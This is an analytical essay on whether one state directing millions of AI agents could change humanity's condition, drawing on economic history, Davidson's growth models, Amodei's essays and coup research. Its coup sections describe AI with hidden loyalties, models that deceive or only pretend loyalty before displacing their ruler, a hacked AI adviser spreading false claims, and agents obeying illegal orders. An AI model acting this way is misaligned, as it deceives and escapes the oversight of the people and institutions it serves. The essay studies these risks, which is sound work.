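# Could one state's coordinated use of AI affect all of humanity?

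## What counts as an effect on the whole species, and what a state needs to direct AI

A government with several million AI agents could have some audit every tax return in the country, others write and test weapons software, and others search the networks of foreign ministries, all at the same time and toward aims chosen by a few leaders. Economists, political scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether such a government could change the condition of humanity as a whole, and not just of its own citizens or nearest enemies. They disagree partly because they expect different things from AI and partly because they mean different things by a change that large.

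An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a database. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. A state's use of AI is coordinated when its government directs many AI systems, across agencies or tasks, toward aims that its leaders set. If a hundred ministries each buy a writing assistant for their own clerks, that use is not coordinated. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, using information, money, staff and force. Agents matter to state capacity mainly because they could do work that now requires staff.

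To direct AI on that scale, a state needs compute (the chips and electricity that run AI systems) and models, which it can build, rent or seize from a company, or download if a developer has published the trained parameters. It also has to give the agents passwords and legal authority to act, and find officials or other machines that can check whether the agents did what the leadership wanted. National totals don't show how much of this a government can command. The United States had about 74 percent of the world's computing capacity for AI as of May 2025, according to the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the 2026 Economic Report of the President. But private companies put up much of the money behind that capacity. Private investors put $109 billion into American AI and $9 billion into Chinese AI in 2024, while China's public sector spent an estimated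 $56 billion in 2025.

### How large is species-level?

A species-level impact is a change in the survival, numbers, freedom or long-run prospects of most of humanity. One can test a claim of such an impact by asking how many people the change affects, how deeply it alters their lives, and whether anyone could later reverse it. Changes often meet some of these criteria but not others. The mobile phone, for example, reached most of humanity but left most people's freedom and safety roughly unchanged, while a massacre can destroy a whole people without affecting the rest of the world.

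Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, judge outcomes almost entirely by whether they can be reversed. They recognise three extreme endpoints: human extinction, an irrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. On their account, the loss of influence need not begin with a disaster, and people could remain alive and even prosperous. This is a stricter standard than the one for a species-level impact, which need not be permanent.

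### Past changes on this scale

The Industrial Revolution is the usual yardstick, but its annual growth rates were small. British output per head grew by 0.19 percent a year from 1700 to the 1750s, 0.44 percent from the 1750s to the 1800s, and 0.74 percent from the 1800s to the 1850s, according to *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, 2020). Even at the fastest of these rates, output per head takes about 94 years to double. Broadberry argues that Britain stood out less for the speed of its growth than for the absence of reversals, whereas Italy and Spain had bursts of growth and then lost what they had gained.

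Compounded over generations, this opened the gap between Europe and Asia that historians call the Great Divergence. The economic historian Maddison, in *Shares of the Rich and the Rest in the World Economy*, estimated how world output (GDP) moved between regions, in percent of the total:

| | 1820 | 1950 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 32.9 | 4.6 | 15.1 |
| India | 16.0 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Western Europe | 23.0 | 26.2 | 19.2 |
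| United States | 1.8 | 27.3 | 20.7 |

China's share in this table fell mostly because other economies grew. Chinese income per head dropped from 600 to 448 international dollars at 1990 prices, but if it had stayed at 600, China's share in 1950 would still have been only about 6 percent, because the world average more than tripled over the same period.

The early figures deserve some suspicion. Maddison acknowledged the guesswork in his data from before 1870, and the historians who have since rebuilt many of the series from archives attach subjective error margins to them, from under 5 percent for firm figures to over 25 percent for conjectures. Historians also disagree about when Europe pulled ahead. An older school put this by 1500 or even 1300, while Kenneth Pomeranz, who coined the term "Great Divergence", claimed in 2000 that the richest part of China kept level until 1800. Broadberry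 and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, compare that region, the Yangzi Delta, with Britain and the Netherlands and date the break to about 1700. Pomeranz has since accepted an eighteenth-century date, but Jack Goldstone wants to return to a start after 1800. Broadberry (2020), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, replies that Goldstone fails to distinguish economies that grew and then shrank from those that grew and then held their level. For the world as a whole, GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024), which presents the latest edition of Maddison's database, dates the acceleration to after 1820. These uncertainties have little effect on estimates of the gap by 1950.

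No state designed this divergence, but several governments deepened it in pursuit of their own advantage. Maddison traces Europe's earlier lead to printed books and experimental science, trading cities with secure property rights, marriage and inheritance customs, rivalry among neighbouring states, and better navigation. States did plan and carry out colonial conquest, however, and Maddison agrees with the nationalist politicians in China, India and Indonesia who considered colonial policy a major barrier to their economies. The divergence has not proved permanent. Asia's share of world output fell from 59 percent in 1820 to 15 percent in 1950, then rose to about 40 percent by 2003.

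The collapse of the population of the Americas after 1492 affected fewer people, but far more deeply. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying in the Americas after 1492* (Koch, Brierley, Maslin and colleagues, 2019) combines earlier regional estimates to put the population before contact at about 60 million, of whom some 90 percent were gone by 1600. That loss was roughly a tenth of all the people then alive. The middle half of the paper's range for the starting population runs from about 45 to 78 million. Twentieth-century estimates varied much more widely, from about 8 million to over 100 million, because nobody had counted the population and scholars have to project backward from later colonial records. The Spanish and Portuguese crowns licensed conquest and forced labour, but most historians hold that epidemics caused most of the deaths, with war, hunger and displacement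 making them deadlier. No official planned the epidemics or knew how to stop them, and the crowns lost labourers and taxpayers whom they wanted alive. The loss of the peoples and languages that disappeared was never reversed.

In China's famine of 1959–61, a single state did most of the directing. Estimates of the excess deaths run from about 16 to 45 million; Ashton, Hill, Piazza and colleagues (1984), in *Famine in China, 1958-61*, put them at about 30 million, or about one percent of humanity at the time. The estimates differ because researchers disagree about how many deaths went unrecorded and what death rate would have been normal. Beijing ordered the communes and the grain quotas, and central planning made the resulting error worse, though the usual reading is that the leadership did not intend to starve anyone. The famine barely shows in aggregate figures. Maddison estimates that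 China produced 4.6 percent of world output in both 1950 and 1973, and that its population grew from 547 to 882 million between those years. The depth of a change therefore needs its own test, because anyone judging by output alone would miss one of the worst things a government has ever done to its own people.

In these cases, the more control one state had over the change, the smaller the share of humanity it reached. Three hand-picked cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that one government deliberately affecting the whole species would be nearly unprecedented, and that anyone who predicts this has to explain what AI adds.

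### The comparison with the Great Divergence

The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026) and the later chapter in the Economic Report of the President both consider whether AI could bring a second Great Divergence if it proves as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. Both describe AI's future impact as uncertain, turn to what economists can measure today, and treat American dominance as a goal.

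Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American output by 0.9 to 1.6 percent over ten years, and Goldman Sachs expects 7 percent for the world. Among the estimates considered here, the highest for an AI that replaces only part of human labour is 20 to 45 percent over ten years, again for the United States. If a country with a quarter of world output gained the full 45 percent while everyone else stood still, its share would rise to just under a third. That would matter a good deal in world politics, but it is much smaller than the fifteenfold rise in the American share between 1820 and 1950.

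If AI could do every human task, growth could be much faster. The White House chapter cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which output grows by 45 percent a year. After ten years of such growth, an economy would be about forty-one times its original size. If the rest of the world again stood still, the same country would then produce more than nine tenths of world output. The comparison with the Great Divergence therefore depends almost entirely on a kind of AI that both documents place outside their scope, and also on the assumption that other countries don't get it.

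### Power over whom

A country's share of world output measures, at best, its power relative to other countries. Rulers can also gain power over their own population, and a small group can gain power over the state. In an AI-enabled coup, for example, a few people would seize power by using AI in place of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation they would otherwise need. These kinds of concentration of power can occur separately. Nineteenth-century Britain extended its rule abroad while Parliament widened the vote at home, and a junta can capture a state too weak to threaten its neighbours. One kind can also lead to another, since a group that captured the state with the strongest AI would gain control of its police as well as its lead over other countries.

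Guarding against a state requires different measures from guarding against a faction inside it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse list human takeover, by whoever controls the most advanced AI, as a danger separate from takeover by the AI itself. They propose distributing data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties, both within and across countries. Spreading data centres over several countries would limit what any one of them could do to the others, but it would do much less to stop a faction inside one of them. The relevant measure against a faction is keeping the best AI available to many parties within that country.

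The most useful distinction for describing the relation between rulers and ruled comes from the sociologist Mann's *The autonomous power of the state* (1984). Despotic power lets rulers act without routine negotiation with the rest of society, while infrastructural power lets a state reach into society and carry out its decisions. Chinese and Roman emperors had almost unlimited despotic power but little infrastructural power. Mann compares them to the Red Queen from *Alice*, who could have anyone at hand beheaded, though people were fairly safe once out of her sight. A modern democracy has far more infrastructural than despotic power. Its leaders cannot kill or expropriate their opponents at will, but the state taxes income at source, stores records on everyone and can enforce a decision almost anywhere within a day.

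Mann combines the two kinds of power to get four types of state. Feudal states were weak in both, and imperial states were strong only in despotic power. He calls modern democracies "bureaucratic" because they carry out decisions well but do not choose their own goals. States strong in both are "authoritarian", and Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union came closest. He thinks even these two traded some infrastructural power for despotic power, since neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain, where people took part more willingly. He finds that infrastructural power has grown over the long run, while despotic power has risen and fallen without a trend.

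AI agents seem to belong on Mann's list of techniques that extended the reach of states, alongside literacy, coinage and the telegraph. He adds that no such technique belongs to the state alone. Companies, churches and rebels learned to read too, so a technique can strengthen a whole society without shifting the balance of power between it and its government. This is a reason to doubt that better AI means stronger rulers. But Mann concedes that a state with more reach is more likely to have despotic power over individuals and marginal groups, and *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) argues that infrastructural power can be used for despotic ends, especially in wartime. If despotism reduced the dictatorships' reach because they needed willing people to carry out their orders, agents that do the same work without having to be willing might also restore some of that reach.

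### From concentrated power to harm

Suppose that power does become very concentrated. It still doesn't follow that a catastrophe comes next. The two largest national shares in Maddison's table belong to China in 1820 and the United States in 1950. China was about to fall behind. The United States imposed an embargo on China, but Maddison also credits it with Marshall aid and with a working international order that helped western Europe to the fastest growth in its history. (Output is a crude stand-in for power, and China's share in 1820 came largely from the size of its population.)

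An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show more. In their failure analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki break it into steps: something goes wrong, the effects reach the real world, they spread, attempts to intervene fail, and so do attempts to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. For a state with millions of agents, this means showing how its influence would cause harm, whether deliberately or by mistake, how the harm would cross borders, why courts, generals, voters and foreign governments would all fail to stop it, and why nobody could repair the damage. Sienicki and Sienicki also write the general problem as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), between what AI systems can do and what people can do to understand and interrupt them. Nobody can yet calculate this gap because, as they admit, neither quantity has an agreed unit. They also admit that a growing gap does not by itself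 mean that control is inadequate.

Correction could become harder if technology advances much faster than people and institutions can respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and each improvement speeds up the next, could produce a century of technical progress in a decade. They illustrate this by imagining the twentieth century running ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. During an intelligence explosion, people would still think, and elections and courts would still proceed, at about their present pace. The strength of this argument depends on a forecast of very fast progress that many economists reject.

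Current AI systems fall well short of what most of these scenarios require, though the gap is shrinking. The White House chapter judged that agents could not yet carry out substantive projects by themselves. Its chart of the length of software tasks that AI completes half the time ended at tasks that would take a human engineer about five hours. METR, the organisation behind that chart, has since put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) it warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) still say that many catastrophic scenarios depend on capabilities that nobody has demonstrated.

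There are five main views on what a state could do with such systems. The first is that a leading state could overpower or outgrow all the others and so gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. The second is that a state with obedient AI would no longer need its people as soldiers, officials or taxpayers, and would lose its strongest reason to listen to them. Third, some writers fear error or war on a vast scale more than anyone's victory. Fourth, sceptics of rapid change expect AI to spread slowly through economies and armies, and power to spread with it. Fifth, many strategists trust rival states to prevent any one of them from dominating, or think democracies should take the lead.

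## The view that a leading state could overpower or outgrow all others

Bostrom's standard for a decisive strategic advantage is so high that a state able to defeat any single rival would not meet it if the others could unite against it or catch up later. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) is mainly about individual AI projects, but according to Katja Grace's chapter summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), he thought that large powers might monitor a promising project or take control of it. He also treats gaining a decisive advantage and using it as separate questions.

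A state that used its lead to the full would create a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control such things as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship or a democratic world republic, and Bostrom thinks a good one could end arms races. A bad one would be worse than any bad government so far, because it would have no neighbours, and many of the usual remedies for bad government depend on other states. Rivals overtake or invade a state that ruins its economy, its people emigrate, foreign inventions reach it anyway, and reformers can point to a better-run country next door. Bostrom adds that surveillance and mind-control technologies might let a singleton suppress internal challengers forever, in which case nobody could reverse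 the change.

### How long a lead has to be

In the historical cases Bostrom examined, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Such a lead becomes decisive only if progress is very fast during that time. If progress is also accelerating, a project that starts slightly late can be far behind when the first one reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

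Many people have replied that progress will be gradual and that several projects will advance side by side. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered them in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He later added numbers in comments on Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which covers the economic route to the same end. He estimates that over the past century, a 20-year lead in military technology would have let a small nation beat a large one (he suggests 40 for anyone who doubts that 20 is enough). If AI makes everything move a hundred times faster, a six-month lead equals 50 years at the old pace. At the tenfold speed-up that MacAskill and Moorhouse use as an illustration, it equals five years, well short of his threshold. Nobody has measured the threshold or the speed-up, so these figures clarify the disagreement but can't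 settle it.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in a guest passage of Grace's summary that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A state that already produces a quarter of world output would need only a threefold gain on everyone else to match them all combined, so a state would need a much less abrupt jump than a laboratory to dominate.

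The historical parallels are weaker than they look. The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires are a common example of a few hundred men with better technology defeating millions. Readers of Grace's summary objected that the Spanish owed much of their success to epidemics and local rebels. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could also recruit human factions. Presumably, a state that directs AI could too.

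The American atomic monopoly is a closer parallel because the holder was a modern state. From the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and several senior officers wanted to strike the Soviet Union before the monopoly ended. The idea never got past a strategy exercise, and Eisenhower balked at the expected death toll. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a blog post by pimpale that tells this story, counts political will as part of the advantage. By its definition, a state has a decisive strategic advantage only if it could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology and plausibly would. It's also unclear that the few bombs of the 1940s would have been enough, since the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry.

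### A country of geniuses with an army

Leopold Aschenbrenner claimed in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military and economic advantage. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has since described in more detail what the owner might do with it.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work by itself for days or weeks. The hardware that trained the model could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks how a national security adviser should view the appearance, around 2027, of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of 50 million such minds, each much more capable than any Nobel laureate and thinking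 ten times as fast as humans. He finds it hard to see how other countries could defend themselves if one country's military owned all of it and no other country had an equivalent, and he compares the contest to a war between humans and mice.

Amodei lists four instruments that such a state could use:

- **Autonomous weapons.** Millions or billions of armed drones, each with its own AI and all under the direction of a stronger one, might defeat any army in the world. They could also follow every citizen around at home.
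- **Surveillance.** An AI that can break into any computer system could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so openly.
- **Propaganda.** An AI agent that gets to know a person over several years could gradually change most of that person's opinions.
- **Strategic advice.** A "virtual Bismarck" would work out how best to use the other three, and would improve diplomacy, research and economic policy as well.

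Drones are the obvious weapon for one state to use against another, but Amodei suspects that surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country without there ever being a clear moment when a nuclear threat would make sense.

In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei doubles the population to 100 million and assigns 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science, with the rest left for other work. He writes that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing the US Marines of the Second World War. At least 450 years separate the two armies, so for the comparison to hold, military technology would have to advance about 150 times faster than it did historically. With a tenfold speed-up, three years would bring 30 years of progress, roughly the gap between the armies of 1914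 and those of 1944. The army of 1914 would still lose badly, but it would understand the weapons used against it.

All of this is reasoning from analogy, and Amodei says that he doesn't mean to convey certainty or even likelihood. The weakest step is from intelligence to military force. Ten million geniuses assigned to drone manufacture would still need factories, metal and time to test prototypes, and an army would have to learn to use the new weapons before they were effective. Amodei acknowledges in his definition that the response time of the physical world may limit his geniuses, but he argues that they could take control of existing robots, speed up the design of new ones, and pay or manipulate people to do the rest. That seems plausible over several years but much less so over six months, which weakens the argument if the leading state is only six months ahead.

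Other countries could also build drones and harden their networks. Amodei replies that these defences would only work with AI about as good as the attacker's. He worries that they may never get it, because an intelligence explosion could let the leader keep extending its lead. The military route, like the economic one, therefore depends on whether a lead in AI grows or shrinks. Even if several states had comparable AI, so that none could conquer the others, Amodei thinks each could still repress its own people and be very hard to overthrow, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

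He ranks the actors that worry him by severity. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because China combines the second-best AI with an autocratic government and a working surveillance state. Democracies with strong AI come second. They have a legitimate need for some of these tools, but so few people would be needed to operate them that a government could get around the usual safeguards. Non-democratic countries that host large data centres come third, because they might seize those centres, and AI companies come fourth. He admits that this is awkward for him to say as the head of an AI company.

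Other entries on Amodei's list are awkward too. Anthropic supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, and the chip export controls he recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors. These interests don't make him wrong, and someone interested only in sales would be unlikely to put his own industry on the list. But his ranking depends on his judgement of what each government would want to do. If he ranked them by capability alone, the United States would come first because it leads in computing capacity.

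### Outgrowing everyone else

In an August 2025 essay for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson asks whether a state could gain a decisive advantage peacefully, by growing until the rest of the world hardly mattered. He calls the essay speculative, and he sets aside the possibility that other countries would go to war to stop that state.

Economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. American output is about eight times British output, and if both grow at 3 percent a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century. A lead widens only if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that the growth of world output accelerated over the past 10,000 years. More output supported more people, who had more ideas and produced still more output. This feedback loop weakened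 when richer families began to have fewer children, and for about 150 years income per head in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate. AI that could do all human work, including physical labour, would restore the loop, because a country could turn output directly into more workers by building chips and robots.

Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is an economy's output at the start, t is time in years, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The equation follows from a simple assumption, that an economy's growth rate equals k times its current output. An economy twice as large therefore grows twice as fast, and the gap feeds on itself.

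Take two economies of 60 and 40 units, with no trade or copying between them, and let k be 1/1800:

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3.3% | 40 | 2.2% | 60% |
| 20 | 180 | 10% | 72 | 4% | 71% |
| 29 | 1,800 | 100% | 112.5 | 6.3% | 94% |

The smaller economy follows the same path 15 years later, reaching 180 in year 35. But a 15-year lag matters far more when output can double in a single year. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 30, which means that the model has stopped applying and that some limit on energy, materials or knowledge must slow growth before then.

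How far a leading country could outgrow its rival depends on how fast growth becomes, as Davidson shows with an example in a footnote. At today's 3 percent growth, a country that is 50 percent larger than its rival is 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times larger. Amodei guesses that an economy with powerful AI would sustain growth of 10 to 20 percent a year, which is far above what rich countries manage today but slower than doubling every two years. At those rates, a 14-year lead would make the leader about 4 to 13 times larger, with 79 to 93 percent of the two countries' combined output. That is a huge lead, but the smaller country would still have some economic weight.

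### Trade, supply chains and the fear of being next

Trade changes the calculation because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off while the rest of the world kept trading, the rest would be the larger economy and would outgrow it. In Davidson's view, the United States also couldn't bargain for a larger share of output, because its share would shrink toward nothing if it were alone. The leader, or its bloc, therefore needs more than half of world output for the argument to favour it.

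Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce most of the world's output, based on the precedent of Britain, whose share rose eightfold, from 1 to 8 percent. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now 1:3. Multiplying the American side by eight makes it 8:3, which gives the United States nearly 73 percent of the total (Davidson gives 72, and "about 70" in the main text). The same calculation takes China's ratio from 1:4 to 8:4, or two thirds of the total.

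Davidson's arithmetic is fine, but the British precedent gives his argument little support. He places the eightfold rise "during the industrial revolution", but his footnote dates it from 1500 to 1900, and Britain had hardly any industry for much of that time. Britain also finished with 8 percent of the world economy. Its growth from a small economy to a fairly large one is little evidence that a large economy can grow to make up most of the world's.

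Outgrowing all others looks easier for a bloc than for one state, since the United States and its allies already produce over half of world output. Davidson's figures are 25 percent for the United States, 15 for the European Union, 4 for Japan, 3 for Britain, 2 for Canada and 1.5 for Australia. These add up to 50.5 percent, so on these numbers the bloc would lose its majority if Australia alone left.

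But no country is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips takes many steps in many countries, and Davidson's example is ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest circuits. He imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output by two-thirds. A leader that produced more than half of the world's output would still do so, and if its output were doubling every year, it would soon recover. The leader might also avoid a sudden break, either by using the threat of one to get a favourable deal or by separating from the others gradually.

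His reply assumes that everyone loses the same share of output. If a leader with 60 percent of total output fell to a third of its former level while the others fell only to half of theirs, the two sides would produce the same amount, and the leader would have given up its majority. In the comments, Davidson himself argues that a company like ASML could hold out for a large share of the gains, or wait a few months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo expects superintelligent AI to get around any such company by hacking it, buying it or outbidding it for its suppliers.

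A bloc that outgrew the world would also set a dangerous precedent for its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom band together and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and people who foresaw this might refuse to start. He offers four replies: the bloc might take the risk anyway, as plotters do in a coup; a common ideology might hold it together; AI might make binding promises possible; and if the bloc is a single country, its government can prevent a breakaway. He finds ideology and government power the most convincing. But the reply about government power doesn't apply to an alliance of sovereign states, which he considers the most likely case. The United States would have 25 of such a bloc's 50.5 percentage points, just short of the majority it would need to leave its allies behind, and the allies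 would presumably see that risk.

### Factories, and resources in space

Output needs machines and buildings as well as ideas, so a state's ability to outgrow all others depends heavily on how quickly machines can build more machines. Davidson puts the world's stock of productive capital at about $400 trillion. He calculates that a single company with $1 trillion of self-copying equipment and a nine-month head start would have to double its stock every month to overtake everyone else. He estimates that doubling would take about a year when AI first matches human abilities, though he now thinks it could be faster by the time software progress levels off. A state would start with far more capital than such a company. If the United States has a quarter of the world's capital, in line with its share of output, two doublings would take it past the rest of the world, provided that the rest did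 not grow. This somewhat overstates the state's advantage, because most existing capital, such as houses, roads and offices, can't copy itself.

Davidson's second argument concerns resources that nobody owns yet, above all solar energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A state with a temporary lead could use it to claim the rest, and would then hold more than 99.9 percent of the available resources. He leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 60 percent of the solar system. Others would see what was at stake and try to stop it, but whoever arrived first might have an advantage that nobody could overcome.

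Even dividing the solar system's resources in proportion to economic output could preserve a leader's dominance. Without new resources, the leader eventually reaches the limits of technology and stops growing, and the others catch up. But if it claims its share of the solar system while it has 90 percent of world output, it will still own 90 percent of the energy when the others match its technology. This argument explains how a country that became dominant in the way the first argument describes might stay dominant. It also depends on industry in space on a scale nobody has come close to building.

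### What Davidson concludes

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect even AI that can do all human work to speed up growth very much. If they are right, the larger economy has no growing advantage, and his first argument fails.

A state with a far larger economy might also be unable to dominate others. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, wrote to Davidson that the American economy is already 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States still can't dominate a country with nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that his essay should have addressed this, but he suspects that a state so far ahead would eventually find a way to disable a rival's arsenal.

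He is most troubled by the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. American companies would compete to sell AI and robots abroad, and the US government would have to block many sales that made Americans richer. He doubts that many Americans would accept becoming poorer to exclude other democracies. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. He also raises the possibility that a small group could seize power in the United States, use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy, and block these sales itself.

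## The view that a state with obedient AI would no longer need its people

A small group that seized the American government today would still need millions of people to go on working for it. Soldiers and police would have to follow its orders, officials carry out its decisions, and workers and companies keep producing and paying taxes. Any of them could refuse, resign, strike or work badly. Even a single large undertaking can take a great many people. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. A ruler has to persuade, pay or frighten all these people, which limits what he can ask of them.

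On this view, AI matters because it could do the work a state now needs its people to do, without having to be persuaded. Some proponents expect a sudden seizure of power, while others expect governments to stop depending on their citizens over many years, without anyone planning it. In both versions the state's own people suffer first. The harm would reach most of humanity only if the regime extended its power abroad or the same thing happened in many countries, and it would be far worse if nobody could ever remove these regimes.

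### Seizing power with machines

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the sudden version in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely face coup attempts, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Davidson and his co-authors ask what would happen if machines replaced those soldiers. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to do the work of troops. They acknowledge that such AI was far beyond anything available when they wrote.

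In the simplest case, AI systems are openly loyal to one leader, meaning only that they carry out that person's orders even when the law or other officials forbid it. This can happen without anyone setting out to build a private army. In one hypothetical scenario, a military rushes to buy robots as tension with a rival rises. The head of state, who is the legal commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so the robots carry out some of his illegal orders.

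A leader could gain a lot of power without armed robots. In another scenario, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI agents that put his directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but he still replaces staff with more agents. Governments often hold legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. With cheap agents, a leader could search every opponent's taxes, permits and campaign accounts for violations and leave his friends alone. Each case might be legal, so a court would have to look at the whole pattern to find anything wrong. This is the most realistic part of the argument, because it requires only office work and ordinary political motives. But as long as people carry the weapons, a president who goes too far still depends on their obedience.

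Hidden loyalties are harder to guard against. An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve its institution while secretly working for someone else, as a spy does. A parliament could approve the rules for such a system and inspect its chain of command without finding anything wrong. Because thousands of agents can be copies of the same model, one compromised model could also mean a compromised workforce. The report considers a senior executive of an AI company the most likely beneficiary, though an official or a foreign government could also be behind it. Researchers have already trained models to deceive users about their aims, but that deception was basic and easy to discover. Detection methods will improve, but auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to the model and its training data. Hidden loyalties could therefore endanger rulers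 as well as serve them, because a government could believe that it directs millions of agents when someone else does.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. If everyone had them, different groups could keep one another in check. But training costs are rising, and by April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions. A government might merge the leading projects for security reasons. Inside a project, fewer employees would need the best models once AI did the research, while executives and senior officials could demand access for themselves. People with exclusive access wouldn't need the army's machines to obey them in advance. They could get political and legal advice that no opponent could match, break into military systems, or build weapons.

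In one scenario, the army is still mostly human, but its officers rely on a single AI adviser. A handful of plotters hack the adviser and make it tell everyone at once that a coup already has broad support. Past coups have often worked similarly. A few battalions were enough when the rest of the army thought the matter was settled and stayed out.

After a conventional coup, the new ruler has to keep his supporters happy. After an AI-enabled coup, he could replace them with AI, including his closest allies. If the AI systems had only pretended to be loyal, they might then replace him. According to the report, the risk is significant, but countermeasures could make it very low. Its scenarios show how a coup could happen but not how likely one is, because each depends on institutions handing over a great deal of authority before anyone insists on safeguards. Hadshar also points out in her own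 profile that no single institution makes all the world's important decisions today, so a ruler who captured even the most powerful government could still be far from controlling the world.

### Revenue without taxpayers

Governments might also gradually stop serving their citizens without anyone planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also supply the labour and thought that keep them running. The second reason is easy to overlook because no one has seen a society without it. In the United States, workers have received around 60 percent of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output.

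Kulveit and colleagues' argument about states builds on the work of Charles Tilly, who studied how European states formed. Governments that needed taxes, skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to educate people and give them political rights. South Korea and Taiwan invested in schooling and the rule of law while they were autocracies, and both became democracies about two generations later. But rulers who depend on people may also invest in making them docile. Agustina Paglayan, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, found that governments often expanded primary schools after outbreaks of internal violence, to teach obedience.

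AI could weaken this dependence in several parts of the state at once. If machines produced most of the wealth, they would also produce most of the tax revenue. Automated police and armies would have no family in the crowds they were ordered to disperse. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the law, ordinary people might struggle to deal with it at all. Each step would look reasonable at the time, because AI agents would be cheaper than officials and a country that held back could fall behind its rivals. Crime and petty corruption might fall. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant.

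In this outcome, unlike in a coup, the leaders may lose control too. The coup report describes the danger of AI that obeys one person too well, while Kulveit and colleagues fear a state whose decisions have become disconnected from citizens and even from politicians.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes the same loss of dependence in terms of class. He presents his scenario as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. He argues that industrial countries built welfare states partly to prevent socialist revolutions. If AI and robots made production, innovation and military strength independent of a country's population, elites would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to pay for a universal basic income. They might withdraw into isolated households that machines supply and protect. Carvalho's closest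 precedent is the devastation of indigenous societies under colonial rule.

Carvalho's scenario fits badly with the idea that a leading state could outgrow all others. He expects people who compete with AI to invest less in learning and have fewer successful people to imitate, so human productivity collapses and total output may shrink. Such a country could fall behind other countries even if its government were very secure.

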